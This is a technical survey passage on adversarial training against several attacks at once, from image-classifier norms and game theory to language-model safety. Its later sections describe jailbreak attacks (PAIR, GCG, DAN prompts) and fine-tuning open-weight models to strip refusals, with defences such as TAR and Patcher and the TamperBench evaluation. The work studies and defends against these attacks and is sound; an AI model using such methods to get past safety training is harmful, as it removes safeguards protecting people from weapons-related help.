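*Cooperation or Competition* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gave a theoretical reason why MAX and MSD might train badly. It modeled the attacks as players bargaining over the direction of each update. In what the paper called player domination, one attack has the largest loss at every step, so it supplies every gradient and the others have no influence.

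They proved that it occurs for a linear classifier on data much like Tramèr and Boneh's, with the $\ell_\infty$ attack dominating. The linear calculation above suggests that this is because the $\ell_\infty$ attack shifts the score the most when weights are spread over many features, even if its radius is numerically much smaller than the others.

Domination can then stop training from converging. Suppose a weak feature has mean 0.1 for images labelled $+1$ and the attack can move it by 0.25. If the classifier gives the feature a positive weight, the attack lowers its mean to $-0.15$. The defender refits the classifier to the altered data, and the weight turns negative. The next attack raises the mean to 0.35, the weight turns positive again, and the cycle repeats.

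The example depends on the defender refitting completely against the previous round's attack, but real training takes small steps. The same flipping would occur with the $\ell_\infty$ attack alone, so having several attacks on the list does not cause it.

Another theorem in the paper states that, for smooth, strongly convex losses and small steps, every player's loss rises over time under domination. As printed, this can't be right for the dominating attack, because under those assumptions a gradient step on its loss lowers that loss. The theory shows how MAX can neglect attacks, but it doesn't establish that MAX fails to converge in general.

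The proposed remedy, AdaptiveBudget, changes the attacks' radii during training. For each batch, the defender measures the length of the training gradient from each of the three attacks. The defender keeps the radius of the attack with the middle length and multiplies each of the other two radii by the ratio of its attack's gradient length to the middle one. With lengths 6, 3 and 1, the first radius doubles and the last shrinks to a third of its size. This is meant to train the network hardest on the attack it handles worst, so that this attack no longer dominates later.

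The next table gives accuracy against all three attacks together, before and after adding AdaptiveBudget. It reports the better result from the paper's two ways of measuring gradient length. The MNIST tests used projected gradient ascent, and the others used AutoAttack.

| Data | MAX | MSD | AVG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 21.2 → 61.4 | 59.7 → 62.1 | 55.4 → 59.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 37.6 → 42.9 | 41.6 → 43.4 | 36.6 → 42.5 |
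| CIFAR-100 | 12.2 → 20.6 | 21.0 → 21.5 | 16.1 → 19.5 |

AdaptiveBudget helped every method, and AVG improved by 5.9 points on CIFAR-10, slightly more than MAX. AVG always uses every attack's gradient, so no attack can dominate it. Some of the benefit must therefore come from something other than preventing one attack from dominating, perhaps simply from training with more varied radii.

The MNIST figures also need caution. In the same tests, which used only gradient-based attacks, a network trained only against $\ell_\infty$ attacks kept 52.1% accuracy against all three attack types. Maini and colleagues added gradient-free attacks when they tested a similar network, and it kept 3.7%. The masked gradients described above would produce such a gap, so the gradient-only tests probably overstate the other MNIST results too.

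### The case for each side

A model can have a low average error and still fail completely against one attack. Suppose model A misclassifies 10% of images under each of 20 attacks and 100% under a 21st, for an average error of 14.3%. Model B misclassifies the same 20% of images under all 21 attacks. A scores better under AVG, but an attacker who can choose the attack will break A every time and B only 20% of the time. In Maini and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, AVG had a milder form of this problem, with 65.2% accuracy against $\ell_\infty$ attacks and 39.2% against $\ell_1$.

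Training with MAX can greatly increase the loss from one attack to slightly reduce the loss from another. Suppose the first attack causes the loss $5+0.01(x-2)^2$ and the second causes $x^2$. MAX gives $x=2$, where the losses are 5 and 4, while AVG gives $x\approx0.02$, where they are about 5.04 and 0. If the attacker can always use the first attack, MAX is better by about 0.04. If the attacker has only the second, the loss is 4 under MAX and almost 0 under AVG. Training with MAX separately for each image limits this problem to the images on which the first attack is the worst.

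None of the experiments tests this directly by adding an attack that cannot be defended against, but they do show that MAX often fails to balance the attacks it trains on. In the MNIST experiment of *Cooperation or Competition*, the MAX network kept about 67% accuracy against $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks but only 21.2% against $\ell_\infty$. The theory of domination predicts that MAX would neglect $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ instead. Maini and colleagues found that MAX favoured $\ell_\infty$ when they trained it for longer.

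Whether MAX or AVG does better varies between studies. On MNIST, MAX led by 7 points in one study and trailed by 34 in another, even though the second study reused the first's published code and hyperparameters. On CIFAR-10, MAX trailed by 6 points in the first study and led by 1 in the second. The ranking can also depend on the attack used for testing. On CIFAR-100, MAX scored 21.1% to AVG's 18.6% under projected gradient ascent but trailed AVG under AutoAttack.

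MAX is not necessarily the best way to train a network, even though the maximum is the right way to measure a finished one against an attacker who can choose among attacks. MSD and learned weights both scored higher than MAX on the measure that MAX is supposed to optimise.

### The cost of a longer list

The compute needed for MAX and AVG grows in proportion to the number of attacks. We can estimate it roughly for CIFAR-10 with the settings of Maini and colleagues, counting a forward pass as one unit and a backward pass as two. The three attacks take 40, 50 and 50 steps, each with one forward and one backward pass, so they need 420 units per batch, against 120 for the $\ell_\infty$ attack alone. MSD needs 300, because each of its 50 steps computes one gradient and runs three extra forward passes to compare the candidates. AVG also needs more memory because it trains on all the altered images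 at once, and Tramèr and Boneh had to halve the batch size for it.

With 21 attacks, the difference in training time becomes large. Wang and colleagues, whose bandit method samples one attack per step, started from networks that were already robust to one kind of attack and trained them for ten more passes. AVG took 47,241 seconds on average across three data sets. Picking one attack at random per step took 2,387 seconds, about a twentieth as long. On CIFAR-10, AVG reached a weighted average accuracy of 51.46% under attack, and random picking reached 51.41%.

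The near tie is unsurprising because the gradient of a randomly picked attack's loss is, on average, the gradient of the average loss. The gradient of MAX can't be estimated from one random attack in this way.

The bandit method adjusts the sampling probabilities during training. It favours attacks whose own loss has been falling and whose use coincides with falling losses under other attacks. It took 2,408 seconds and reached 51.79%, a gain too small to rely on, given the spread between repeated runs. These percentages are averages over attacks, so they don't show how well the networks would do against an attacker who picks the best of the 21.

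The same study measured the trade-offs between attacks. The researchers took a CIFAR-10 network trained against $\ell_\infty$ changes, trained it briefly on one attack at a time, and recorded its accuracy against the others. Training on $\ell_p$ attacks improved robustness to most of the simulated distortions, such as fog and blur, but training on most distortions reduced robustness to $\ell_p$ attacks. Training on a distortion called Pixel even lowered accuracy against Pixel itself. The changes in accuracy across all the pairs added up to a net loss.

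### Results in 2026

Recent work reports small gains. *S2O* (2026) adds a penalty on correlations between a network's weights, which lengthens training by about 20%, and combines it with a 2024 method that makes the network's outputs similar under different kinds of attack. The paper tests a ResNet-18 trained this way on CIFAR-10, using AutoAttack under all three norms at two sets of radii. The earlier figures in the table come from its comparison.

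| Method | $\ell_\infty$ 2/255, $\ell_2$ 0.5, $\ell_1$ 12 | $\ell_\infty$ 8/255, $\ell_2$ 1.5, $\ell_1$ 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and Boneh, 2019 | 56.4 | 35.6 |
| Output matching, 2024 | 59.1 | 37.1 |
| Output matching with S2O, 2026 | 59.9 | 37.5 |

By this comparison, seven years of work added 3.5 points at the smaller radii and 1.9 at the larger ones. The table gives no spread between runs, so the last gains of 0.8 and 0.4 points could be noise. At the larger radii, the newest network classifies 74.9% of unaltered images correctly but misclassifies half of those under at least one attack.

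At the smaller radii, its accuracy against all three attacks, 59.9%, equals its accuracy against $\ell_1$ alone. The $\ell_1$ attack broke every image that either of the other two broke, so an attacker gains nothing from adding them. At the larger radii, the $\ell_2$ attack broke almost every image that any of the three broke, and accuracy against it alone is 37.6%.

The difficulty also appears in other architectures. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) reports lower robust accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 when the attack spans all three norms. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) still uses the 2020 MSD network as a test subject, alongside networks trained against only one norm.

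## What changes when the players randomise or learn from round to round?

We can also read the attack weights $\lambda$ as the probabilities with which the attacker picks each algorithm. Since no weighted average of the losses exceeds the largest loss, an attacker who sees $x$ first gains nothing by randomising. Randomness starts to matter when the defender also randomises.

### Mixing over models

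Suppose the defender has two trained models and the attacker has two attacks, with these losses:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Attack 2 | 1 | 0 |

Whichever model the defender deploys, one of the attacks causes a loss of 1. If the defender instead picks the model for each input with a fair coin toss, each attack fails half the time, and the expected loss is 0.5.

This works only while the result of the toss stays secret. An attacker who sees which model came up picks the matching attack, and the loss is 1 again. An attacker who knows only the probabilities can cause a loss of $\max_y\mathbb E_x f(x,y)$, and one who sees the draw can cause $\mathbb E_x\max_y f(x,y)$, which is never smaller. Pokutta and Xu therefore recommend randomising only against an opponent who doesn't act after seeing the decision. Repeated attempts also weaken the protection. If the defender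 tosses again for every attempt and the attacker needs one success, the attacker succeeds within ten attempts 99.9% of the time.

Averaging the models' outputs sometimes removes the need for secrecy. If the loss is convex in the output, as squared error is, the loss of the average output is at most the average of the losses, whatever the attack. The averaged model then does at least as well as drawing one model in secret does on average. Classification error, which counts only right and wrong answers, isn't convex, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

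Now let $M_{ij}$ be the loss of model $j$ under attack $i$, and let $q$ be the defender's list of probabilities. Von Neumann's minimax theorem states that, for any finite table of losses,

$$\min_q\max_\lambda\sum_{i,j}\lambda_iM_{ij}q_j=\max_\lambda\min_q\sum_{i,j}\lambda_iM_{ij}q_j.$$

The common value is the value of the game. Without mixing, the loss in the example is 1 if the defender commits first and 0 if the attacker does. With mixing, it is 0.5 in either order, and a pair of mixtures that attains it is a Nash equilibrium. Here, the attacker's own randomness protects it when it has to commit first.

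### Finding the mixtures by repeated play

One way to compute good mixtures is to play the game many times and let both players learn. A player's regret after $T$ rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single choice in hindsight, with the opponent's moves held fixed. (For the attacker, who wants large losses, the subtraction is reversed.) A no-regret algorithm makes the regret per round shrink to zero as $T$ grows. In multiplicative weights, a standard example, the player starts with equal weights on all options and picks each option with probability proportional to its weight. After every round, it reduces each option's weight according to how badly that option did.

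Suppose the players choose $x_t$ and $y_t$ in round $t$ and end with regrets $R_x$ and $R_y$. Adding the two definitions cancels the losses they actually incurred and leaves

$$\max_y\frac1T\sum_tf(x_t,y)-\min_x\frac1T\sum_tf(x,y_t)\le\frac{R_x+R_y}T.$$

The first term is the worst expected loss of a defender who draws one of $x_1,\dots,x_T$ at random. The second is the loss that the attacker's past mixture guarantees whatever the defender plays, so it can't exceed the value of the game. The random draw's worst expected loss is therefore within $(R_x+R_y)/T$ of the best possible mixture's.

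If $f$ is convex in $x$, the defender can deploy the average $\bar x$ of its past choices instead of drawing one at random. Pokutta and Xu proved that the true worst case at $\bar x$ is within the same distance of the lowest achievable one. Their proof does not require $f$ to be concave in $y$, but it assumes that the attacker has a no-regret algorithm, which for a neural network assumes away the difficulty of the attacker's search. A network's loss is also nonconvex in its weights, so the guarantee does not cover averaged weights, and the defender still needs the secret draw.

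Their explicit-maximum construction covers several kinds of attack at once. Attack $i$ chooses its own $y_i$ and causes the loss $f_i(x,y_i)$, and the defender faces

$$F(x,y_1,\dots,y_k)=\max_{\lambda\in\Delta_k}\sum_i\lambda_if_i(x,y_i).$$

(The printed definition leaves out the sum.) The defender runs a no-regret algorithm on $F$, and each attack runs one on its own $f_i$, ignoring the others. If every $f_i$ is convex in $x$, the worst case at $\bar x$ exceeds the lowest achievable one by at most $(R_x+\max_iR_i)/T$, where $R_i$ is the regret of attack $i$. The bound includes only the largest of the attacks' regrets, so adding an attack that is no harder to learn than the others doesn't increase the attacks' part of the bound.

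Attacks that learn separately can still miss the best joint attack in individual rounds. In an example by Pokutta and Xu, $x$ has two coordinates, each set to $1$ or $-1$ by a coin toss in every round, and attack $i$ causes the loss $\tfrac12|x_i-y_i|$. If each attack always replies 0, it causes a loss of 0.5. No fixed reply does better on average, so neither attack has any regret. If both had always replied 1 instead, at least one would have caused a loss of 1 in three quarters of the rounds, and the larger of the two losses would have averaged 0.75. The theorem still holds because it concerns $\bar x$, which is close to $(0,0)$, where no pair of replies causes a loss above 0.5.

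### Attackers who anticipate the draw

Many no-regret algorithms choose at random, and their guarantees assume that the opponent's move doesn't depend on the current round's draw. Pokutta and Xu call an opponent *anticipatory* if its move does depend on that draw. With the two models above, an anticipatory attacker causes a loss of 1 in every round, although either model alone would fail in only about half of them. The defender's regret is about $T/2$, so the regret per round doesn't shrink as $T$ grows.

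The attacker in adversarial training is anticipatory by design, because the attack starts from the model's current weights, which already include the effects of any randomness. Deterministic algorithms such as online gradient descent are safe against this attacker because they make no random draw to anticipate. Multiplicative weights keeps its guarantee if the loss is convex and the player can use the weighted average of the options, but loses it if the player draws one option at random with the same weights as probabilities.

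Pokutta and Xu found that a 2015 theorem on robust optimisation by Ben-Tal and colleagues did not account for this. In their counterexample, one player chooses by a randomised method and the other, who wants a high score, always replies to the choice actually made. The second player scores at least 1 in every round, so according to the theorem the average reply should guarantee nearly 1. But the average reply never guarantees more than $-0.2$, while a fixed reply exists that guarantees 0.

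Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2018), in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Robust Learning*, applied repeated play to a classifier whose inputs an attacker can corrupt. The attacker may replace each input with one of $k$ corruptions, which the defender knows during training. Their algorithm, which extends earlier work by Feige, Mansour and Schapire, works as follows:

1. Give the $k$ corruptions of each training input equal weights.
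2. Fit a classifier to the weighted corruptions.
3. Increase the weight of every corruption that the classifier got wrong, and rescale so that each input's weights again add up to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for $T$ rounds, then classify new inputs with a random draw from the $T$ classifiers.

The classifier in step 2 is chosen in response to the attacker's current weights, which is harmless because the weights change deterministically. With $n$ training inputs, $4n\ln k/\varepsilon^2$ rounds bring both players within $\varepsilon$ of optimal play on the training set. For 1,000 inputs, four corruptions and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is about 555,000 rounds, each of which requires finding the best classifier for the weighted data. The bound shows that the method works in principle, but it takes too much computation to train a large network.

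A longer list of corruptions also requires more data. The number of training inputs Attias and colleagues need for their result to generalise to new inputs grows in proportion to $k\log k$. Their corruptions don't depend on the classifier, so each one acts like a constant attack algorithm. The replies in a toolkit usually change with the weights, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

### One attack against several classifiers

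An attacker can face the reverse problem of altering an image to fool several classifiers without knowing which one will be used. Perdomo and Singer (2019), in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, look for the random mixture of perturbations that minimises the highest accuracy among the classifiers. If one perturbation fools only classifier A and another fools only classifier B, any fixed choice leaves one classifier always right, but choosing between the perturbations by coin toss lowers the accuracy of both classifiers to 50%.

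The method runs multiplicative weights over the classifiers. In each round, the attacker seeks the most damaging perturbation under the current weights. Classifiers that it fools lose weight, so the next perturbation focuses more on those it did not fool. The final attack draws at random from the perturbations of all the rounds. With $n$ classifiers, on the order of $\ln n/\delta^2$ rounds give a mixture within $\delta$ of the best.

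The hard part is finding the most damaging perturbation in each round. For linear classifiers, the decision boundaries divide the space of images into convex regions, one for each combination of predicted labels, and the attacker can search them one by one. With $n$ classifiers and $m$ labels there can be $m^n$ regions, and the problem is NP-hard if $n$ may grow with the size of the image. For neural networks, Perdomo and Singer used projected gradient steps on a weighted sum of losses. Each loss drops to zero once its network is fooled, so that network no longer affects the steps.

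The test used five pretrained ImageNet networks and 100 images that all five classified correctly, with changes to the images of $\ell_2$ norm up to 0.8. The table's last column uses whichever network does best on each image.

| Attack | Average accuracy of the five | Accuracy of the best network |
|---|---|---|
| Best attack designed for one network | 70.2% | 99% |
| Attack on the averaged outputs | 26.2% | 55% |
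| One perturbation, equal weights | 16.2% | 36% |
| Random mixture | 15.1% | 24.2% |

Mixing barely changed the average accuracy but lowered the best network's accuracy by 12 points. The best network's accuracy also limits the defender's, so against this attack no secret mixture of the five networks could classify more than 24.2% of these images correctly, even with different probabilities for each image.

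The quality of the search matters a great deal. In a test with five linear classifiers for three MNIST digits, the best classifier had 16.8% accuracy against the mixture built by exact search and 52% against the one built with gradient steps.

In *Adversarial Regression with Multiple Learners*, Tong, Yu and colleagues (2018) studied a related game in which the learners are separate organisations. Each trains its own linear regression model, and then an attacker who has seen all the models sends the same altered data to everyone, as spammers do. This attacker cares about the sum of its results across the learners, so its objective contains no maximum. They replaced each learner's loss with a simpler upper bound and proved that the resulting game has exactly one equilibrium, in which all $n$ learners choose the same weights $\theta$. A learner can find these weights by minimising the ordinary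 squared error plus a penalty proportional to $(n+1)\|\theta\|^4$, which grows as more organisations share the same attacker.

### Attackers who keep learning

The toolkit assumes that the attacker restarts each round. If the attacker instead continues from the previous round, the defender no longer has a fixed function $g$ to minimise, and both players may keep changing their choices without settling. Even no-regret algorithms guarantee only that the players' *average* choices approach an equilibrium, and the choices in each round can still circle around it.

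The simplest such process is alternating best response, in which each player makes its best reply to the other's last move. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues analysed it in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022) for a linear classifier when the attacker can shift every feature by up to $\varepsilon$. They call a feature non-robust if its average size for a given label is at most $\varepsilon$, so that the attacker can cancel or reverse it. The classifier then keeps reversing the sign of its weight on such features, as in the cycle described earlier. They proved that the weights never converge if there are enough non-robust features and if the data and the penalty on large weights meet some conditions.

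The same game has an equilibrium, and the classifier is the same in every equilibrium, with zero weight on all the non-robust features. The attack that supports it moves the average of each non-robust feature exactly to zero, rather than as far as possible, so the classifier can learn nothing from that feature.

For a linear classifier, the attacker's best reply has a formula, so the defender can find a robust classifier by substituting that formula into the loss and minimising the worst case directly. Balcan and colleagues compared this method with alternating training on synthetic data with one robust feature that matched the label 70% of the time and about 2,000 weak, non-robust ones. Alternating training gave 100% accuracy on clean data and 0% under attack, while minimising the worst case gave 70% on both.

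Balcan and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and varied the number of gradient steps the defender took between attacks. With one step, the two methods were about equally robust. With two steps, the accuracy of alternating training under attack fell by about 10 points, and with three by almost 20. This follows from the formula for the best reply, though they found it surprising. The best reply adds $\varepsilon\|x\|_1$ to the expression inside the loss, where $x$ is the list of the classifier's weights. The slope of this term is $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(x)$, which is also the slope the defender gets by holding the attack fixed. The two methods therefore compute the same gradient when the defender takes one step per fresh attack, but a second step uses an outdated attack. Ordinary adversarial training usually takes one step per attack,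 so the non-convergence theorem doesn't apply to it directly.

An attacker who learns might also plan ahead. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2025) studies a learner who commits to an algorithm for the whole repeated game, and an opponent who knows the algorithm and chooses the best sequence of moves for itself. Whatever the opponent plans, a no-regret defender's average loss in a finite game can't exceed the value of the zero-sum game by more than its regret per round. But this guarantee is weak when the opponent's aims aren't exactly opposed to the defender's. In repeated auctions, for instance, a seller can leave some no-regret bidders with none of the benefit from trading.

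Arunachaleswaran and colleagues ask which algorithm the learner should commit to if it knows only how likely each of several types of opponent is. They show how to construct the best no-regret algorithm in polynomial time. Without the no-regret requirement, their method for maximising average payoff is fast only if the game or the number of types is small, and they prove that a key step is NP-hard in general. Their games have a short list of moves and known payoffs for each type, a setting very different from choosing network weights.

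### Training two language models against each other

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking and a defending language model at the same time. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request without changing its meaning, and the defender answers the rewritten version. A third model judges the answers by comparing them in pairs.

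Paulus and colleagues deliberately made the game non-zero-sum, because an attacker that won whenever the defender lost could win by making the defender produce gibberish. They instead reward the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. They prove that the game has a unique equilibrium, but the proof seems to let the defender's answer depend on the original request, which the real defender never sees. If the same rewritten prompt could come from a harmful or a harmless request, the defender's best answer would depend on how often the attacker sends each.

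The defender became much safer. For Qwen2.5-7B, the success rate of PAIR, an attack that repeatedly rewrites its prompts in readable language, fell from 45.0% to 7.2%. The success rate of GCG, which searches for strings of characters that need not be readable, fell from 61.6% to 25.3%. An earlier method that trained a single model to play both roles did slightly better against GCG, at 23.4%. However, the training also reduced Llama 3.1 8B's compliance with harmless requests, from 98.8% to 69.9% in one test.

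Paulus and colleagues also repeated the Qwen training with parts of the method removed. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks on three sets of ready-made prompts. (The row labels in the published table are one line off, and the labels here match the paper's main results.)

| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 |
| Full method | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
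| Attacker does not learn to attack | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| No averaging of past weights | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

Training against an attacker that kept learning made the defender safer, mainly on WildJailbreak, but most of the improvement occurred even without the attacker's learning. Averaging the models' weights made a bigger difference. In the full method, copies of both models with moving-average weights generate the prompts and answers used for training. Without averaging, each model trains on text from the latest versions, and Paulus and colleagues suggest that it overfits to recent changes. Balcan and colleagues saw a similar problem when their classifier fitted the latest attack too closely. The guarantees for averaged play don't extend to the weights of language models, so the only evidence that averaging helps here is experimental.

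## What happens when the attacker's algorithm is a training run?

Some developers publish the weights of their language models for anyone to download and modify. They usually train the model to refuse harmful requests first, but an attacker can *fine-tune* it (train it further on their own data) and remove the refusals. The attack algorithm is then a learning algorithm that takes the released weights, trains for some number of steps and returns new weights. A toolkit is a list of such training runs, which differ in their data, length, learning rate (the step size) and optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes).

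### The defender's loss after fine-tuning

Write $\theta$ for the released weights, previously $x$, and $f(w)$ for the defender's loss at weights $w$, such as how readily a model with those weights gives harmful help. If training run $i$ turns $\theta$ into $A_i(\theta)$, the defender faces

$$g_i(\theta)=f(A_i(\theta)).$$

The released weights $\theta$ affect the loss only through $A_i$, the attacker's training run. If the defender holds the attacker's output fixed, the loss no longer depends on $\theta$, so the partial gradient is zero. The defender of an image classifier can train on the partial gradient alone, but here the entire gradient comes from how the training run's output changes with $\theta$.

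Suppose the attacker takes $T$ steps of gradient descent on its own loss $h$, starting from $w_0=\theta$. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla g(\theta)=\big(I-\eta\nabla^2h(w_0)\big)\cdots\big(I-\eta\nabla^2h(w_{T-1})\big)\,\nabla f(w_T).$$

In the theory of Fiez and colleagues, the attack always restarts from the same point, so its sensitivity to the defender's choice starts at zero. Here the training run starts at $\theta$ itself, so the sensitivity starts at one. Each step then shrinks the sensitivity in directions where $h$ curves upwards and increases it where $h$ curves downwards.

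For example, let $h$ be quadratic, with $\eta$ times its curvature equal to 0.1 in one direction and 0.001 in another. After 64 steps, about 0.1% of any change the defender made in the first direction survives, compared with 94% in the second. In the second direction, 61% survives after 500 steps and 5% after 3,000.

If $h$ had a single minimum and every run reached it, the attack would return the same weights whatever the defender released, and no defence would be possible. Neural networks have many minima and real attackers stop after a finite number of steps, so the defender's choice of $\theta$ can affect the result. But an attacker with enough computing power can also ignore $\theta$ and train a new model from scratch. If the list of attacks includes that run, the toolkit objective can't fall below that run's loss for any $\theta$. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa,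 Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) therefore excludes attackers who can use a significant fraction of the original training compute.

### An attacker who also wants a capable model

The toolkit assumes the attacker keeps the run that is worst for the defender, but someone who fine-tunes a model for misuse usually wants it to be both harmful and capable. Suppose one run gives the defender a loss of 0.9 but leaves the model barely coherent, while another gives a loss of 0.7 and preserves the model's abilities. The attacker keeps the second, so the defender's actual loss is 0.7.

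The maximum, 0.9, is still an upper bound, since it covers whichever run the attacker keeps. But the defender may work on defending against runs that nobody would use. The actual loss is also harder to minimise than the maximum, because it can jump when a small change in $\theta$ makes the attacker prefer a different run, and weakly convex functions have no jumps.

Because of the attacker's second requirement, the defender can also make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general abilities. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveys fifteen defences and classes three as this kind of "self-destruction". The other twelve mainly try to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour.

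### TAR: training against simulated fine-tuning

Tamirisa and colleagues applied their method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion weights. They aimed to withhold specialist knowledge related to biological, chemical or cyber weapons in one set of experiments, and to make refusals last in another.

TAR starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard. For withholding knowledge, the safeguard pushes the model's internal signals on the relevant text towards random vectors. Fine-tuning easily undoes this on its own, so the second stage repeats these steps:

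1. Pick a simulated attack at random and fine-tune the current weights with it for 64 steps.
2. At several points along the run, measure a tamper-resistance loss on text that the attack did not train on.
3. Compute the gradient of that loss at the attacked weights, and use it to update the weights from before the attack.
4. In the same update, include the gradient of a second loss that preserves the model's ordinary abilities.

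The objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb E_{A}\big[\mathcal L_{\text{TR}}(A(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal L_{\text{retain}}(\theta),$$

where the expectation is over attacks $A$ from the training list.

Step 3 approximates the gradient by replacing the product of matrices in the chain rule with the identity, as if the attacked weights moved one for one with $\theta$. This avoids backpropagating through the attack, but it ignores how much of each change to $\theta$ the attack will erase. In the quadratic example, the true gradient after 64 steps almost disappears in the first direction and keeps 94% of its size in the second, while the approximation keeps both components at full size.

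The choice of tamper-resistance loss mattered a great deal. Tamirisa and colleagues first tried the obvious option, maximising the attacker's own training loss, but the model learned to raise that loss sharply for only the first few steps of the attack, after which the attacker quickly recovered. They therefore rewarded high entropy after the attack, meaning predictions spread evenly over all possible next tokens (words or parts of words). By the end of training with this loss, the simulated attacker made little progress at any point in its run. For refusals, they used a loss that favours refusing over complying.

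For each field of knowledge, TAR made 750 updates using a training list of six attacks. The tests used 24 to 26 attacks of 500 steps each, some with optimisers and data that were not in the training list. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where guessing gives 25%.

| Field | No defence | Best of four other defences, after attack | TAR, after attack | Other subjects, without → with TAR |
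|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 61.3 | 35.2 | 67.3 → 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 44.3 | 27.1 | 68.2 → 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 41.3 | 28.6 | 68.2 → 60.7 |

TAR was much more resistant than the other methods, but it lost an average of 10.6 points on unrelated subjects. For biosecurity, a weaker setting of $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ kept accuracy on other subjects at 62.5%, and accuracy after attack was 39.9%.

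The results for refusals were weaker. After fine-tuning, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9% of the time with TAR and 72.5% with the original model. Before any fine-tuning, they succeeded 31.4% of the time with TAR and 14.7% with the original, so TAR made the model less safe against attackers who don't fine-tune it.

### What the maximum would cost

TAR trains on the *average* over sampled attacks, and the table averages over the test attacks. TAR's resistance varied when the attacker trained only a small set of added weights, and at some learning rates not used in training, so an attacker who tries several methods will do better than the table's average.

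The choice of attacks on the training list also matters. Early versions of TAR failed against attacks that combined target text with ordinary text. Without such an attack on the list, accuracy on biosecurity questions was 58.7% after two attacks of this kind and averaged 44.9% over all 26 attacks. Adding a 64-step attack of this kind to the list lowered these figures to 29.7% and 35.2%.

As with image attacks, training on the maximum would mean running every attack before each update. TAR simulates one 64-step attack per update, or 48,000 attack steps over 750 updates. Running all six training attacks before each update would take 288,000 steps. Running all 26 test attacks at their full length of 500 steps would take 9.75 million, about 200 times as many as TAR used.

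The defender could take the maximum over run lengths with almost no extra compute. A 64-step run passes through every shorter run, and TAR already measures the loss at several points along it, so the defender could train on the worst of these points instead of their average. The experiments with image attacks don't show whether this would help, because which approach did better varied between studies. None of the methods described below trains on the worst of several simulated runs.

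### Testing against the worst of many runs

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses the maximum for testing. It covers 21 open-weight models and nine kinds of attack, including two that simulate harmless fine-tuning. For each pair of model and attack, a search program tried 40 settings (7,560 attempts in all) and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general test by at most a tenth. Harmfulness is scored from 0 to 1, based on how fully and convincingly a model complies with harmful requests.

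Without the limit on lost ability, the search could pick a version of one model whose score on the general test had dropped from 59% to 18%. Such a model complies with harmful requests but may not be capable enough to give real help.

All 21 models, including five with published defences, reached a harmfulness above 0.74 under at least one attack. The published TAR model's worst-case harmfulness was 0.12 lower than the undefended original's. But before any attack, the TAR model scored about 18% on the general test, compared with 45% for the original. The search did not count this earlier loss because it measured lost ability relative to each model's starting score.

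Once each attack had well-chosen settings, letting the attacker choose between attacks added little harmfulness. For the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct, harmfulness averaged 0.85 over the malicious attacks, and the most harmful attack reached 0.88. A longer search might find more harmful settings.

Hossain and colleagues also tested what happens when a defender prepares for an attack that is too weak. They limited the attacker to 64 steps, with harmful examples making up 2% of the data, and tuned the settings of two defences against this attack. One of them, Booster, lowered the harmfulness of a Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 for both defences on all three models tested. Here, tuning against the listed attack barely affected the loss from a stronger one.

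### Simulating longer attacks

One remedy is to simulate longer attacks during training. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces Patcher, a method that makes this practical by reusing each simulated attack many times.

Patcher alternates between two stages. First, it fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, $\delta$. Then it updates the original model 1,000 times with $\delta$ held fixed, minimising

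$$\tfrac12\,\ell(\theta+\delta)+\tfrac12\,\ell(\theta),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on safe answers to harmful requests. The model thus learns to answer safely both as it is and after the recorded change. Fifteen rounds take 4,500 attack steps. Simulating a fresh 300-step attack before each of the 15,000 updates would take 4.5 million.

With $\delta$ fixed, the attacked weights $\theta+\delta$ move one for one with $\theta$, so Patcher makes the same approximation as TAR. If $\delta$ is fresh, the relative error in the gradient is at most

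$$\eta\big(M_-T_{\text{test}}+M_+G\,(T_{\text{test}}-T_{\text{train}})\big)+O(\eta^2).$$

Here $T_{\text{train}}$ and $T_{\text{test}}$ are the lengths of the simulated and real attacks, $M_-$ and $M_+$ are the smoothness constants of the attacker's and defender's losses, and $G$ bounds the ratio of their gradient lengths. The second term vanishes when the simulated attack is as long as the real one. The first term comes from skipping the product of matrices, and it grows with the length of the real attack, no matter how long the simulation is. The bound also assumes that the attacker uses plain gradient descent with the defender's data and learning rate.

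Using the same $\delta$ for $k$ updates adds about $\eta^2M_-M_+Tk$ to the error, where $T$ is the length of the attack. This is $\eta M_+k$ times the first term, so it stays small relative to that term only if $k$ is not too large. Consistent with this, the attacker's success rate on one benchmark rose from 8.8% when Patcher kept each $\delta$ for 200 updates to 11.0% for 500 and 18.2% for 1,000. Simulations of 50 steps gave little protection and simulations of 300 gave much more, but further steps added little.

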